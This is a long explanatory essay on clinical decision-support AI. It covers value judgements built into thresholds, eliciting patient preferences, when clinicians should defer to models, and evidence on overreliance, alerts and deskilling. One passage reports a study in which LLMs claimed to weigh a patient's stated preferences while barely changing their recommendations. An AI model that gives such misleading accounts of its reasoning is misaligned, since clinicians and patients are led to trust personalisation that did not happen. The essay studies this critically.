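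In 2022, Birch, Creel, Jha and Plutynski made a related argument about software that reads mammograms and estimates the probability of cancer. The developer can build in a threshold, so that the software recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the probability is above, say, 70%. Alternatively, the software can give the clinician the probability, or combine it with what the woman has said about the risks she is willing to run. Birch and colleagues argued that only the last two designs are acceptable, because no single threshold suits everyone.

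Their figure of 70% was only an illustration, but under the formula it would be the right threshold only if an unnecessary recall were more than twice as bad as missing a cancer. Hardly any woman would agree with that weighting, yet nobody would notice it from a screen that showed only "recall" or "no recall".

Owen's result also depends on a fixed cut-off, which doesn't change with a man's views on hormone therapy. A man just below the cut-off and a man near the bottom of the scale would both test negative, though the model predicts a larger benefit for the first. Owen would learn more from the predicted benefit than from the word "negative".

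Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that she had overlooked the potential of machine learning to personalise medicine, and had failed to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't justify Watson's rankings. Advice such as "This drug prevents three recurrences per 100 patients" leaves the weighing to the patient, whereas listing the drug as "recommended" does some of that weighing beforehand.

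A better reply is that clinicians impose their values as well. Kähler, Gutzmer and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences of physicians for treatment-related toxicity vs. recurrence in melanoma (GERMELATOX-A)*, put the melanoma questions to doctors at the same skin cancer centres. For immunotherapy with severe side effects, the doctors' median requirement was 35 prevented relapses out of 70, while the patients' was 50. So doctors who advised patients according to their own preferences would recommend the drugs too readily. (The doctors' median age was 32 and the patients' was 60, which may account for part of the difference.)

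Assuming that doctors always favour treatment would not correct for this. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* includes a study by Vaz-Luis in which 42% of patients, but only 18% of doctors, thought six months of chemotherapy worthwhile for one extra month of life. For six extra months, the doctors were slightly keener than the patients.

A fixed threshold in software may be no worse than a doctor's own. However, one company's choice can affect every hospital that buys the product, whereas a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another doctor. But a hospital can inspect and change a software threshold much more easily than a doctor's intuition.

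### Systems that take preferences as input

Software could also ask patients what they want. Birch and colleagues suggested a questionnaire like those that financial advisers use to find out how much risk a client will tolerate. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes older methods, including the standard gamble. Owen would choose between living with the side effects for certain and a gamble that gives him either normal health or death. If he found the two options equally good when the chance of death was 2%, life with the side effects would be worth 98% as much to him as healthy life. Such methods take time, and the answers can change with the wording. Some patients have no settled preference, so Birch and colleagues accept that the software still needs a default, which someone else has to choose.

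Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, use a questionnaire to estimate a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much each patient cares about effectiveness compared with avoiding side effects. Their method then scores each outcome:

*value = w × effectiveness + (1 − w) × freedom from side effects*

Suppose one drug scores 10 for effectiveness and 4 for freedom from side effects, and another scores 7 and 9. A patient who gives effectiveness a weight of 0.8 and freedom from side effects the remaining 0.2 gets more value from the first drug (8.8 against 7.4). If effectiveness has a weight of 0.4 and freedom from side effects 0.6, the second drug is better (8.2 against 6.4).

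Zhong and Wang tested the method only on simulated patients. In the simplest test, with two treatments, it found the best one for 87% of patients when it learned from 300 people and for 97% when it learned from 1,000. An earlier method found it for 71% and 77%. These figures have limited relevance to patients' values, because the simulation made the best treatment depend on patients' other characteristics, and the final decision tree also sorts patients by those characteristics. The questionnaire affects the value the method assigns to the outcomes it learns from. Two new patients with the same characteristics but opposite priorities would therefore get the same recommendation, which is what McDougall wanted to avoid.

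Real decisions often involve more than two outcomes. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, worked with 13 outcomes in Parkinson's disease. Their method learns a preference rule from repeated choices between two sets of outcomes. It limits the number of questions by picking the comparison that would most reduce uncertainty about the treatment's effect and about whom to treat. On partly simulated data, it made smaller errors than existing methods with the same number of questions. But clinical experts are meant to make the choices, so the rule would reflect their values unless patients made the choices instead.

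A doctor can tell an LLM what the patient wants. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether this changes the advice by giving GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 one cancer case and one heart case. Each case came with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. Each model made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

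All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift, depending on the model. For statements with a clear expected direction, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved the way Basu expected, while Gemini's did so only 63% of the time. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't help.

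Basu calls this a form of misalignment, but a small shift in the recommendation may sometimes be correct. A patient with chest discomfort may need much the same tests whatever they think about quality of life. The study used only two cases, each model answered each version once, and no clinician checked the models' ratings of their own advice. Still, when a model writes "given your patient's preference for comfort", a doctor shouldn't take that as evidence that the preference changed the recommendation. The doctor can check by asking again with the opposite preference and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

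The models also differed when the patient had expressed no preference. GPT-5.2 rated its advice 3.5 on average, against 2.0 for Claude and Gemini, so a hospital that chooses a model may also be choosing a default attitude to treatment. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal to put such defaults on a label. Testers would give each system a set of cases in which the decision depends on values, then report whether its choices were closer to those of most patients or most insurers. One label per model may not be enough, since GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case.

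Other systems work directly with the patient. The AI agent in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) helps people plan future care. It uses their stated trade-offs, such as pain against longer life, to predict whether they would want resuscitation, and takes their feedback into account in the next scenario. *Patient-Centered RAG for Oncology Visit Aid Following the Ottawa Decision Guide* (2025) describes a system that helps men with localised prostate cancer think through their options and values. It retrieves information about their concerns and writes questions for them to ask the oncologist. People in a small user study found it relevant and easy to use, but that doesn't show that it led anyone to a better choice. Its advantage for Owen is that it leaves the weighing to him. At his appointment, he could ask how large a benefit is still possible given his "negative" result.

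## When a clinician should defer to the system

Ruth's psychiatrist wants to send her home, and Owen's oncologist may lean towards hormone therapy because the guidelines favour it, but a risk score counts against the first decision and a test result against the second. Whether these doctors should defer depends partly on what deferring would involve.

A clinician who consults a system considers its output alongside everything else and then makes their own decision. A clinician who uses it as a second opinion decides first, then looks at the output and treats any disagreement as a reason to think again. A clinician who defers to it adopts the system's conclusion in place of their own. A system acts by default if its recommendation takes effect unless someone stops it. For example, hospital software might reserve a bed for a patient and block her discharge until a psychiatrist cancels the order.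 On a busy night, this could keep her in hospital without anyone having judged that she should stay.

A doctor can also defer to the system on one question but not another. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, international experts define trust in a medical AI system as giving it discretionary power over a specific task. Owen's oncologist could accept the model's estimate of how much hormone therapy would help him without letting the model decide whether he should have it.

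### The argument for deference

The case for deferring has four premises:

1. The system is more accurate than the clinician on cases like this one.
2. It answers the question the clinician faces.
3. The clinician knows no relevant fact that the system lacks.
4. Clinicians owe their patients the more accurate decision.

If all four premises are true, a doctor who overrules the system makes a worse decision for the patient for no good reason. So a doctor who wants to overrule it should be able to say which premise is false.

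### Statistical prediction and clinical judgement

The first premise has a long history. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared how well skilled people and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas consistently did better, according to the forensic science paper *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. Many clinical psychologists reacted to the findings with hostility.

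Later research mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. In the rest they had no substantial advantage, but a formula that is only as accurate as a doctor still has the merit of always giving the same answer to the same facts.

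Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, state this pattern as a "Golden Rule". When a statistical rule and an expert have the same evidence, the rule's predictions about people are at least as reliable as the expert's, and usually more reliable. The same-evidence condition matters a great deal because a doctor in the room often has more evidence than the rule uses.

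These findings are also hard to apply to a particular clinic. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* points out that many reviews mixed medicine with fields such as finance and education, and that in some newer research simple rules of thumb beat statistical models. The older research also treated the formula and the clinician as rivals, whereas a doctor with a decision support system can use both.

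*Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* states that doctors' intuitive estimates of how long palliative cancer patients will live are mostly inaccurate and too optimistic. Models also outperformed clinicians in the psychiatric study by Bentley and colleagues. Suicide models still make many errors, but *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* suggests that anyone who prefers clinical assessment for that reason has to show that it is more accurate.

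### How much psychiatrists differ

To satisfy the first premise, a system only has to be better than the clinician, and clinicians disagree with one another about difficult admissions. Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026), in *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization for patients*, gave the same invented emergency cases to 246 psychiatrists and trainees at eight American university departments. Two of the cases were meant to be easy, and only one participant got one of them wrong. On five harder cases, participants chose compulsory admission 48% of the time on average, but some admitted nobody and others admitted everyone.

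Five cases are too few to measure one person's habits well. If every participant had tossed a coin for each patient, the standard deviation of their admission rates would have been about 22 percentage points, and a few people would have admitted all five patients or none by chance. The actual standard deviation was 25 points.

Some of the variation was systematic, though. Among fully trained psychiatrists, those on inpatient wards admitted more patients, and those in dedicated psychiatric emergency services admitted fewer. Psychiatrists who believed more strongly that compulsory admission benefits patients, or who held more paternalistic views, also admitted more. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Participants in the Northeast and Southeast admitted more than those elsewhere, which may partly reflect different state laws.

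Neither explanation is reassuring for Ruth, because what happens to her would depend on the attitudes of whichever psychiatrist is working that night, or on chance.

The study by Lavie and colleagues puts a limit on how accurate unaided judgement can be. If psychiatrists split evenly on whether to admit a patient and only one answer is right, half of them are wrong. The patients were invented, so the study can't show who was right, and only 31% of the people invited took part.

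Disagreement among doctors still isn't evidence that any particular system is accurate. Ruth's hospital would need to have compared its model with its own clinicians on its own emergency patients. If it found what Bentley and colleagues found, the first premise would hold for predicting suicide attempts. The premise is easier to defend for Owen, because his oncologist has no other way to tell which men in his risk group will benefit. The alternative is a guideline that gives nearly all of them the same advice.

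Whether a clinician should defer also depends on how accurate the system is in cases like the one at hand. Imagine a system that is right about 850 of 1,000 patients and a clinician who is right about 750. Suppose 100 of these patients have an unusual disease, and the system is right about 30 of them while the clinician is right about 60. The system is better overall, but the clinician should not defer to it about those 100 patients.

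### Whether the system answers the clinician's question

Ruth's score fails the second premise, however accurate it is, because it estimates her risk and not the effect of admission. A treatment rule like the one from the veterans' study would address that effect, but the first premise would be hard to establish without a trial.

Still, the psychiatrist could defer on the narrower question of risk, even if they then decide to send Ruth home. If a well-tested model estimates Ruth's risk at 12% and the psychiatrist's impression is 2%, the psychiatrist should probably use a figure much closer to 12% when deciding what to do.

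Owen's result addresses most of his oncologist's question. It predicts what he would gain from hormone therapy, but not how badly the drugs would affect him.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself described a situation in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the person then learns that the professor has just broken his leg.

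The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is certain, its effect is obvious, and it is too rare for the formula to have learned from it. Few facts about patients meet all three conditions. A clinician may know many things about a patient that the formula doesn't include, but most of them will barely change the probability.

People also tend to find too many exceptions. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes a study in which 14 trainee counsellors predicted students' grades. Eleven were less accurate than a regression formula, and the other three were more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. When counsellors saw the formula's prediction first, they still tended to do worse than the formula, though this result was only borderline significant. The formula did help the weaker counsellors, who predicted as well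 as the good ones with it.

An invented example shows how much depends on deferring in the right cases. In 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, a system is right in 850 and a clinician in 750. They agree in 780 cases, and both are right in 690 of those. They disagree in the other 220, where the system is right in 160 and the clinician in 60.

| What the clinician does when they disagree | Right among the 220 | Right among all 1,000 |
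|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 160 | 850 |
| Always overrides | 60 | 750 |
| Overrides in 40 cases and is right in 30 | 180 | 870 |
| Overrides in 120 cases and is right in 50 | 140 | 830 |

In the third row, the clinician overrides the system only when they know a fact that it lacks. This gains 30 correct decisions and loses 10, so the clinician and the system together do better than either alone. In the fourth row, the clinician finds 20 more cases in which the system is wrong, but overrides it wrongly in 70 cases, so they would do better by never overriding it.

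If both kinds of error are equally bad, a clinician should override the system only when the clinician is more likely than not to be right. Across all 220 disagreements, clinicians were right 27% of the time. Confidence alone doesn't justify overriding, because clinicians presumably felt fairly confident in many of the 160 cases they got wrong. To justify it, a fact the system lacks has to raise the clinician's chance of being right from 27% to more than 50%.

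A clinician who doubts a score can ask whether the system already has the fact behind that doubt. Suppose Ruth's score is high because of an admission eight years ago, and the psychiatrist thinks an admission that old should count for less. Formulas tend to be better than people at deciding how much weight to give a known fact like this. But if the psychiatrist discovers that the admission belongs to another patient with the same name, the score rests on a mistake and the psychiatrist should ignore it.

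The effect of Ruth's sister is harder to judge. Living with someone who will watch over her could well lower Ruth's risk, and the records may not show that she does. But many of the people whose records trained the model also had families, so the model's average already includes some of that protection. The psychiatrist has a reason to adjust the estimate a little, but probably not to discard it. Missing facts can also be reasons not to send Ruth home. If she mentions that she bought a large quantity of tablets this afternoon, even a very low score shouldn't reassure anyone.

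A new scan showing that Owen's cancer has spread beyond the prostate would be a reason to set aside his result. The trial that supports it studied men with localised disease, so the result would no longer be much help in deciding about hormone therapy.

Hospitals could record the reason for each override and check later how often clinicians were right. This works well for diagnosis, because a biopsy or the course of the illness often shows which diagnosis was correct. Admission decisions are hard to check this way, because most people with Ruth's score would come to no harm whatever the psychiatrist decided. Psychiatrists therefore get very little feedback on whether they are good at spotting exceptions.

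### Systems that nobody can explain

The fourth premise is more questionable than it looks. Clinicians owe patients more than accuracy, because even a perfect prediction can't settle how much a patient should mind the side effects. Some philosophers think clinicians also owe patients reasons, which an opaque system can't supply. A system is opaque, or a "black box", if nobody can follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. Owen's test is opaque, so his oncologist can't say in ordinary medical terms why he tested negative.

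Defenders of opaque systems reply that medicine has never insisted on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this position reliabilism and names the philosopher Alex John London among its supporters. Their rationale, according to the paper, is that AI should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

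Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this view. They hold that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- tests against known solutions and real data
- checks that a result isn't an artefact of how the developers built the model
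- a record of successes and failures in use
- the judgement of experts

They also doubt that explanation software solves the problem. It gives an account of how the first system reached its answer, but a doctor needs a reason to trust that account, and the explanation software may be just as opaque. This warning is fair, but people can test explanations. If the software attributes Ruth's score to an old admission, someone can delete the admission from a copy of her record and see whether the score falls.

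Durán and Jongsma say that a system's reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on its result. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors can both believe the algorithm completely, yet one gives antibiotics immediately to be safe, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Their position supports deferring to the system about the facts but leaves open what the doctor should do.

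Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens worry that doctors who disagree with an opaque system will defer to it to protect themselves. When two doctors disagree, each can ask for the other's reasons and perhaps discover an error. A doctor can't examine an opaque system's reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the system has detected something important or made a mistake. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that a doctor who follows such a system can't explain why it recommended a treatment, so the patient can't share in the decision as they should in patient-centred medicine.

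The objection about patients seems weaker in Owen's case. His oncologist can tell him how little men with his result benefited from hormone therapy in a randomised trial, which helps him decide more than a list of tissue features would. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that doctors need to explain what the treatment options would mean for the patient, rather than how the algorithm works. They add that if a system offers only one option, the patient's problem is a lack of choice rather than the system's opacity.

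The objection by Grote and Berens is harder to answer, because a doctor looking for a broken leg needs to know which facts the system used. If Ruth's psychiatrist can't find out what raised her score, they can't tell whether it reflects another patient's admission entered in her record by mistake or an overdose she hasn't mentioned. Opacity can also keep doctors from noticing that the second premise is false. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. It had learned this because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have endangered these patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

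The need for an explanation depends on what other evidence there is. If a randomised trial has tested the decision itself, as trials did for lithium, an explanation has less to add. Without such a trial, doctors have to look for errors inside the system, which is difficult when the system is opaque. Explanation tools offer some help, but *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* notes that they do not establish causes, and that they can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

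### Asking another doctor

Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose using the system as a second opinion in diagnosis, without requiring the doctor to defer to it. The doctor goes ahead if the system's diagnosis matches their own, but must ask another doctor if it differs.

In the invented example, this rule would send 220 of the 1,000 cases to a colleague. Deferring to the system gives the right answer in 160 of those, so the rule improves accuracy only if the colleague helps to get more than 160 right. A colleague with similar training may share the first doctor's mistakes, and the result could easily be worse than deferring. The rule also would not catch the 90 cases in which the doctor and the system agree and are both wrong.

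The rule is meant to keep a human answerable for the decision as well as to improve accuracy. It makes more sense when the colleague can add information, for example by interviewing the patient again, than when the colleague will only read the same notes. For Ruth, a second interview might reveal something, but the survey by Lavie and colleagues suggests that on a difficult case the second psychiatrist's verdict may be close to a coin toss. For Owen, a tumour board already provides several colleagues, but if none of them has a new fact about him, their vote shouldn't outweigh a randomised comparison.

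### Which systems qualify

A clinician should defer to the system when someone has tested it on the exact question at hand, in similar patients, against the realistic alternative. The clinician should also have looked for missing facts and found none that would probably reverse the answer. The test should be recent and local enough to trust. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

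Letting a system act by default needs a stronger justification than deferring to its advice, because nobody may check for information the system lacks. It is reasonable when the action is minor and easy to undo, such as booking a follow-up call, but not for detention, which is serious and hard to undo.

Current systems meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| System | Better than the alternative? | Answers the treatment question? | Reasonable use |
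|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk score | At ranking risk, in some hospitals | No | Consult, or defer on risk alone if tested locally |
| Treatment rule for admission | Unknown outside simulations | Yes | Research |
| Prostate biopsy test | Yes, in a randomised comparison | Yes, for metastasis | Defer on the size of the benefit |
| LLM advice to a tumour board | Not shown for patient outcomes | Yes | Second opinion |

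The entry for LLMs could change quickly, because the models improve faster than researchers can run trials. But higher concordance on past cases wouldn't be enough to change it. A board can still benefit from asking an LLM, since checking a suggestion takes little time and may reveal a missing test.

If the hospital has tested the model, Ruth's psychiatrist can defer to it on her risk, but not on whether to admit her. Owen's oncologist should accept the estimate that hormone therapy would have a small benefit, unless a new finding makes Owen unlike the men in the trial. A hunch that he looks like a man who needs the drugs is not enough. If Owen wants hormone therapy anyway, his oncologist can accept the estimate and still prescribe it.

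## What clinicians do when they receive AI advice

Hospitals often defend decision support systems by saying that a clinician makes the final decision. This protects patients only if the clinician can tell good advice from bad. A psychiatrist who accepted every score would correct none of the software's mistakes, and one who ignored every score would make the same mistakes as without it.

To measure how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, researchers ask them for a decision, show them the advice and let them decide again. Keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice is called underreliance, and giving up a right answer for incorrect advice is called overreliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, makes people switch more often whether the advice is correct or not, so a high rate of switching doesn't by itself show good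 judgment. A better measure is how much more often people switch to correct advice than to incorrect advice.

People are usually only a little more likely to adopt AI advice when it is correct. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. When the advice contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and 20% of the time if it was incorrect. Only four of the datasets came from medicine (two on skin lesions and two on colonoscopy), and the others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos, so these rates are a rough guide to what doctors do.

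In the earlier invented example of 1,000 decisions, the clinician and the system disagreed on 220. The system was right in 160 of these and the clinician in 60. A clinician who switched at the rates above would correct 54 mistakes but change 12 correct decisions to wrong ones. This would raise the number of correct decisions from 750 to 792, which is still 58 fewer than if they always deferred to the system.

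### Psychiatrists

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from machine learning. The researchers had prepared the recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's score for each case was the rating of the drug they chose.

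| Recommendation | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Incorrect | 0.299 |

Incorrect advice significantly lowered clinicians' scores, while the small gain from correct advice could have been due to chance. Clinicians averaged 0.356 across all the cases with advice, almost exactly what they scored without it. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

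The clinicians therefore relied too little on correct advice and too much on incorrect advice in the same experiment. A correct recommendation was worth a full point, so they can't have followed correct advice more than 38% of the time, yet incorrect advice still made their decisions worse. They also felt about equally confident with correct advice, incorrect advice and no advice, so a psychiatrist's confidence would not have shown whether the software had misled them.

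The experiment was harder than real practice in one respect, because Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that clinicians could not learn how far to trust any of them. A psychiatrist who uses one system for years might learn its weaknesses if she finds out how her patients fared. The scores also measure agreement with five experts, not whether patients recovered.

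Psychiatrists may also discount good advice when they think it came from AI. In an online experiment in Canada, 83 psychiatrists and trainees read notes about an invented patient with depression, along with summaries and treatment recommendations. The researchers told some participants that AI had written this material and others that a psychiatrist had. On a five-point scale, correct recommendations averaged 3.1 with the AI label and 3.6 with the human one. Incorrect recommendations averaged about 1.8 under either label. Some of the errors were fairly obvious, such as reducing the dose of a drug that was helping. Participants marked down summaries that left out important facts much less than they marked down incorrect recommendations. The experiment measured only ratings, not whether participants would have treated the patient differently.

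### Alerts that clinicians ignore

Advice can also fail because clinicians don't act on it. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial at Vanderbilt's neurology clinics. A model calculated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days and flagged the 596 of 7,732 visits where that risk was at least 2%. The researchers randomly assigned each flagged visit either to a pop-up that interrupted the clinician or to a passive notice in the patient's record.

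Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of those with a passive notice. But they documented an assessment in only 22% of the pop-up visits, so almost half of the assessments they decided to do were not documented. A year earlier, without any alert, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits, so the passive notice seems to have had no effect.

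The trial can't show that clinicians were wrong to dismiss the alert at the other 58% of pop-up visits, so these visits aren't clear cases of underreliance. The average predicted risk was about 3.4%. If that were accurate, roughly 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days, but the records show no attempts. Screening is unlikely to explain the difference, since clinicians documented it at only 74 visits. Either the records missed attempts or the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics. If the model overestimated it, many of the clinicians who dismissed the alert were right to do so.

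The trial is good evidence that a pop-up can prompt staff to discuss suicide with patients when they otherwise rarely would, but Ruth has already had that discussion.

### Cancer specialists

Oncologists change their minds more readily than these results might suggest. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025), Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues asked clinicians to set the radiation dose for the rest of a past patient's treatment. The clinicians then saw an AI system's recommended dose, with its predictions of tumour control and complications, and could revise their own. Nine clinicians assessed eight lung cancer patients, and eight assessed nine liver cancer patients. They changed 57% of the lung decisions and 47% of the liver decisions, mostly towards the AI's dose.

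Nobody knows whether those changes were improvements. Each past patient had received only one course of treatment, so there was no correct dose to compare with. Niraula and colleagues used the software's own predictions to score the changes and found a slight overall improvement, but this is circular, because an error in the predictions would affect both the advice and the score. The clinicians also agreed with one another somewhat more after seeing the advice. That would be welcome if the advice was good, but bad advice could also increase agreement by leading clinicians to the same mistake.

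Two of the lung evaluators never adjusted a dose, although one of them gave the AI the highest possible trust rating for every patient. The other objected that several trials had found no benefit from higher doses, which is a sensible reason to resist the advice. That doctor did change some liver decisions.

*Oncologists contend with AI-generated treatment options* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 36.8% of 204 oncologists said they would present both options and let the patient decide if AI chose a different treatment from theirs. This was the most common answer, but the oncologists were predicting their own behaviour, which is a reason for caution about surveys.

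Studies in which researchers know the right answer show that doctors often rely too little on good advice in cancer diagnosis too. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors assessed Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Correct advice led them to change a wrong first answer to a right one in 8% of all decisions, but in 16% they ended up wrong despite correct advice. Experts gained less from it than non-experts did.

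This evidence is thinnest for tumour boards. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* describes the recent research on bowel cancer as mainly retrospective comparisons from single hospitals, which means the boards had decided before anyone asked the AI. For example, Birsin, Jeral and colleagues (2025), in *Stage II colon cancer*, compared ChatGPT-5's recommendations with a board's past decisions on 179 patients. When the two disagreed, the model mostly recommended more intensive treatment. The comparison can't show whether boards would tend to follow such advice, which would lead to some patients getting chemotherapy they don't need, or ignore it, in which case the software would make no difference.

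In the Croatian lung cancer study by Vrdoljak and colleagues, the board didn't see the models' advice, and knowing about the comparison with AI made no significant difference to its grades. A fairly cheap experiment could settle much of the question of how AI advice affects a board's decisions. Researchers would ask a board to decide on past cases, show it AI advice containing some deliberate errors, and ask it to decide again.

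### Explanations and warnings

Explanations have mostly not helped clinicians spot bad AI advice. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians did worst when an incorrect recommendation came with a list of the facts in the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. They scored 0.262 on average, significantly below the 0.357 they scored unaided. The differences between the types of explanation were small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that this type did more harm than the others, but it clearly didn't protect clinicians from the bad advice.

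In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues reported a randomised experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with breathing failure. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When clinicians also saw explanations that could have exposed the bias, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

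One likely reason is that an explanation can be accurate about the patient and still support the wrong treatment. If the software lists insomnia and an earlier failed drug, the psychiatrist checks the record, finds both, and feels reassured, although neither fact shows that the recommended drug is right. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) cites a study in which members of an oesophageal cancer team were more likely to accept AI suggestions that came with explanations. Greater acceptance helps only when the suggestion is good. An explanation is more useful when it points to something that could turn out to be false, such as the old admission behind Ruth's score that might belong to another patient.

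AI that lists treatments to avoid and leaves the choice to the doctor can also mislead, as can AI that recommends a treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested both designs on treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the AI wrongly warned against a good treatment, 4.1% of clinicians chose it, compared with 15.5% of clinicians without AI. When the AI recommended a poor treatment, 26.8% chose it, compared with 8.0% without AI.

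Clinicians who saw a poor recommendation also seemed to choose similar treatments more often without adopting the recommendation itself, though this could have been chance. These similar treatments were optimal far more often than treatments unrelated to the advice, so partial reliance may reduce the harm from poor advice. Partial reliance also means that a hospital can't assume a doctor ignored the software just because the final decision differs from the recommendation.

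### Loss of skill

All of these experiments tested clinicians who had learned their work without AI. Their ability to catch errors may decline if they rely on software for years. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22% afterwards.

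A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. Detecting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from interviewing a suicidal person or weighing up treatments, so the result makes loss of skill plausible in those tasks but does not show that it happens.

Overreliance on AI is a particular concern in psychiatry because suicide risk models, like those at Mass General Brigham, depend on what clinicians record. If psychiatrists start asking fewer questions because they expect a score from the model, they will lose practice and record less of the data the model needs. Berger and colleagues describe early evidence from education that people can come to rely too heavily on AI, but also some benefits when people attempt a problem themselves before getting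 help.

### Remedies, and what a busy night does to them

Berger and colleagues warn that people are more likely to default to a system's suggestion when they are short of time and know that it usually outperforms them. A remedy that works in an online experiment may therefore fail in a busy emergency department. This is an inference, because the experiments above didn't compare the remedies in rushed and unhurried conditions.

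A hospital could hide Ruth's score until the psychiatrist has recorded a provisional decision. People who decided before seeing the AI's advice kept their right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, which suggests that deciding first protects against bad advice. But they also rejected two-thirds of the correct advice. Recording a decision first takes little time, since the psychiatrist has to reach one anyway. The danger is that a hurried psychiatrist will enter a guess just to see the score, and then defend the guess.

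Showing uncertainty makes sense in principle, because "12 in 100 people like this harm themselves within a year" is harder to mistake for a verdict than "high risk", but there is little direct evidence that it improves decisions. In the radiotherapy experiment, clinicians saw the model's uncertainty, and some remarked that the error bars looked too small. A safeguard depends on this kind of scrutiny, but these clinicians had up to an hour for eight or nine patients. An emergency psychiatrist can read a single probability quickly but probably won't study a graph.

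Training takes no time during the shift, but teaching clinicians about AI in general may only make them more sceptical. In the study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident and slightly less accurate. The study did not randomly assign clinicians to learn about machine learning, so other differences between them may explain these results. Practice on local cases with known outcomes, including cases the software got wrong, seems more promising, but it has not been tested.

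Alerts that appear only when the clinician and the system disagree would interrupt clinicians less often. This matters because clinicians in the Vanderbilt trial ignored the passive notice and still dismissed most pop-ups. These alerts would work only if the clinician's judgement were entered in the software and addressed the same question as the model's output. Ruth's high score conflicts with a psychiatrist's rating of her risk as low, but not with a plan to send her home. On a busy night, an occasional alert is more likely to get attention than a constant stream, but no alert would appear when the psychiatrist and the model made the same mistake.

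The remedy with the best evidence is to have a second person settle disagreements between the first person and the AI. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie if they differ. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Among dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, it improved accuracy by 3 points, while adding explanations to the advice did not help.

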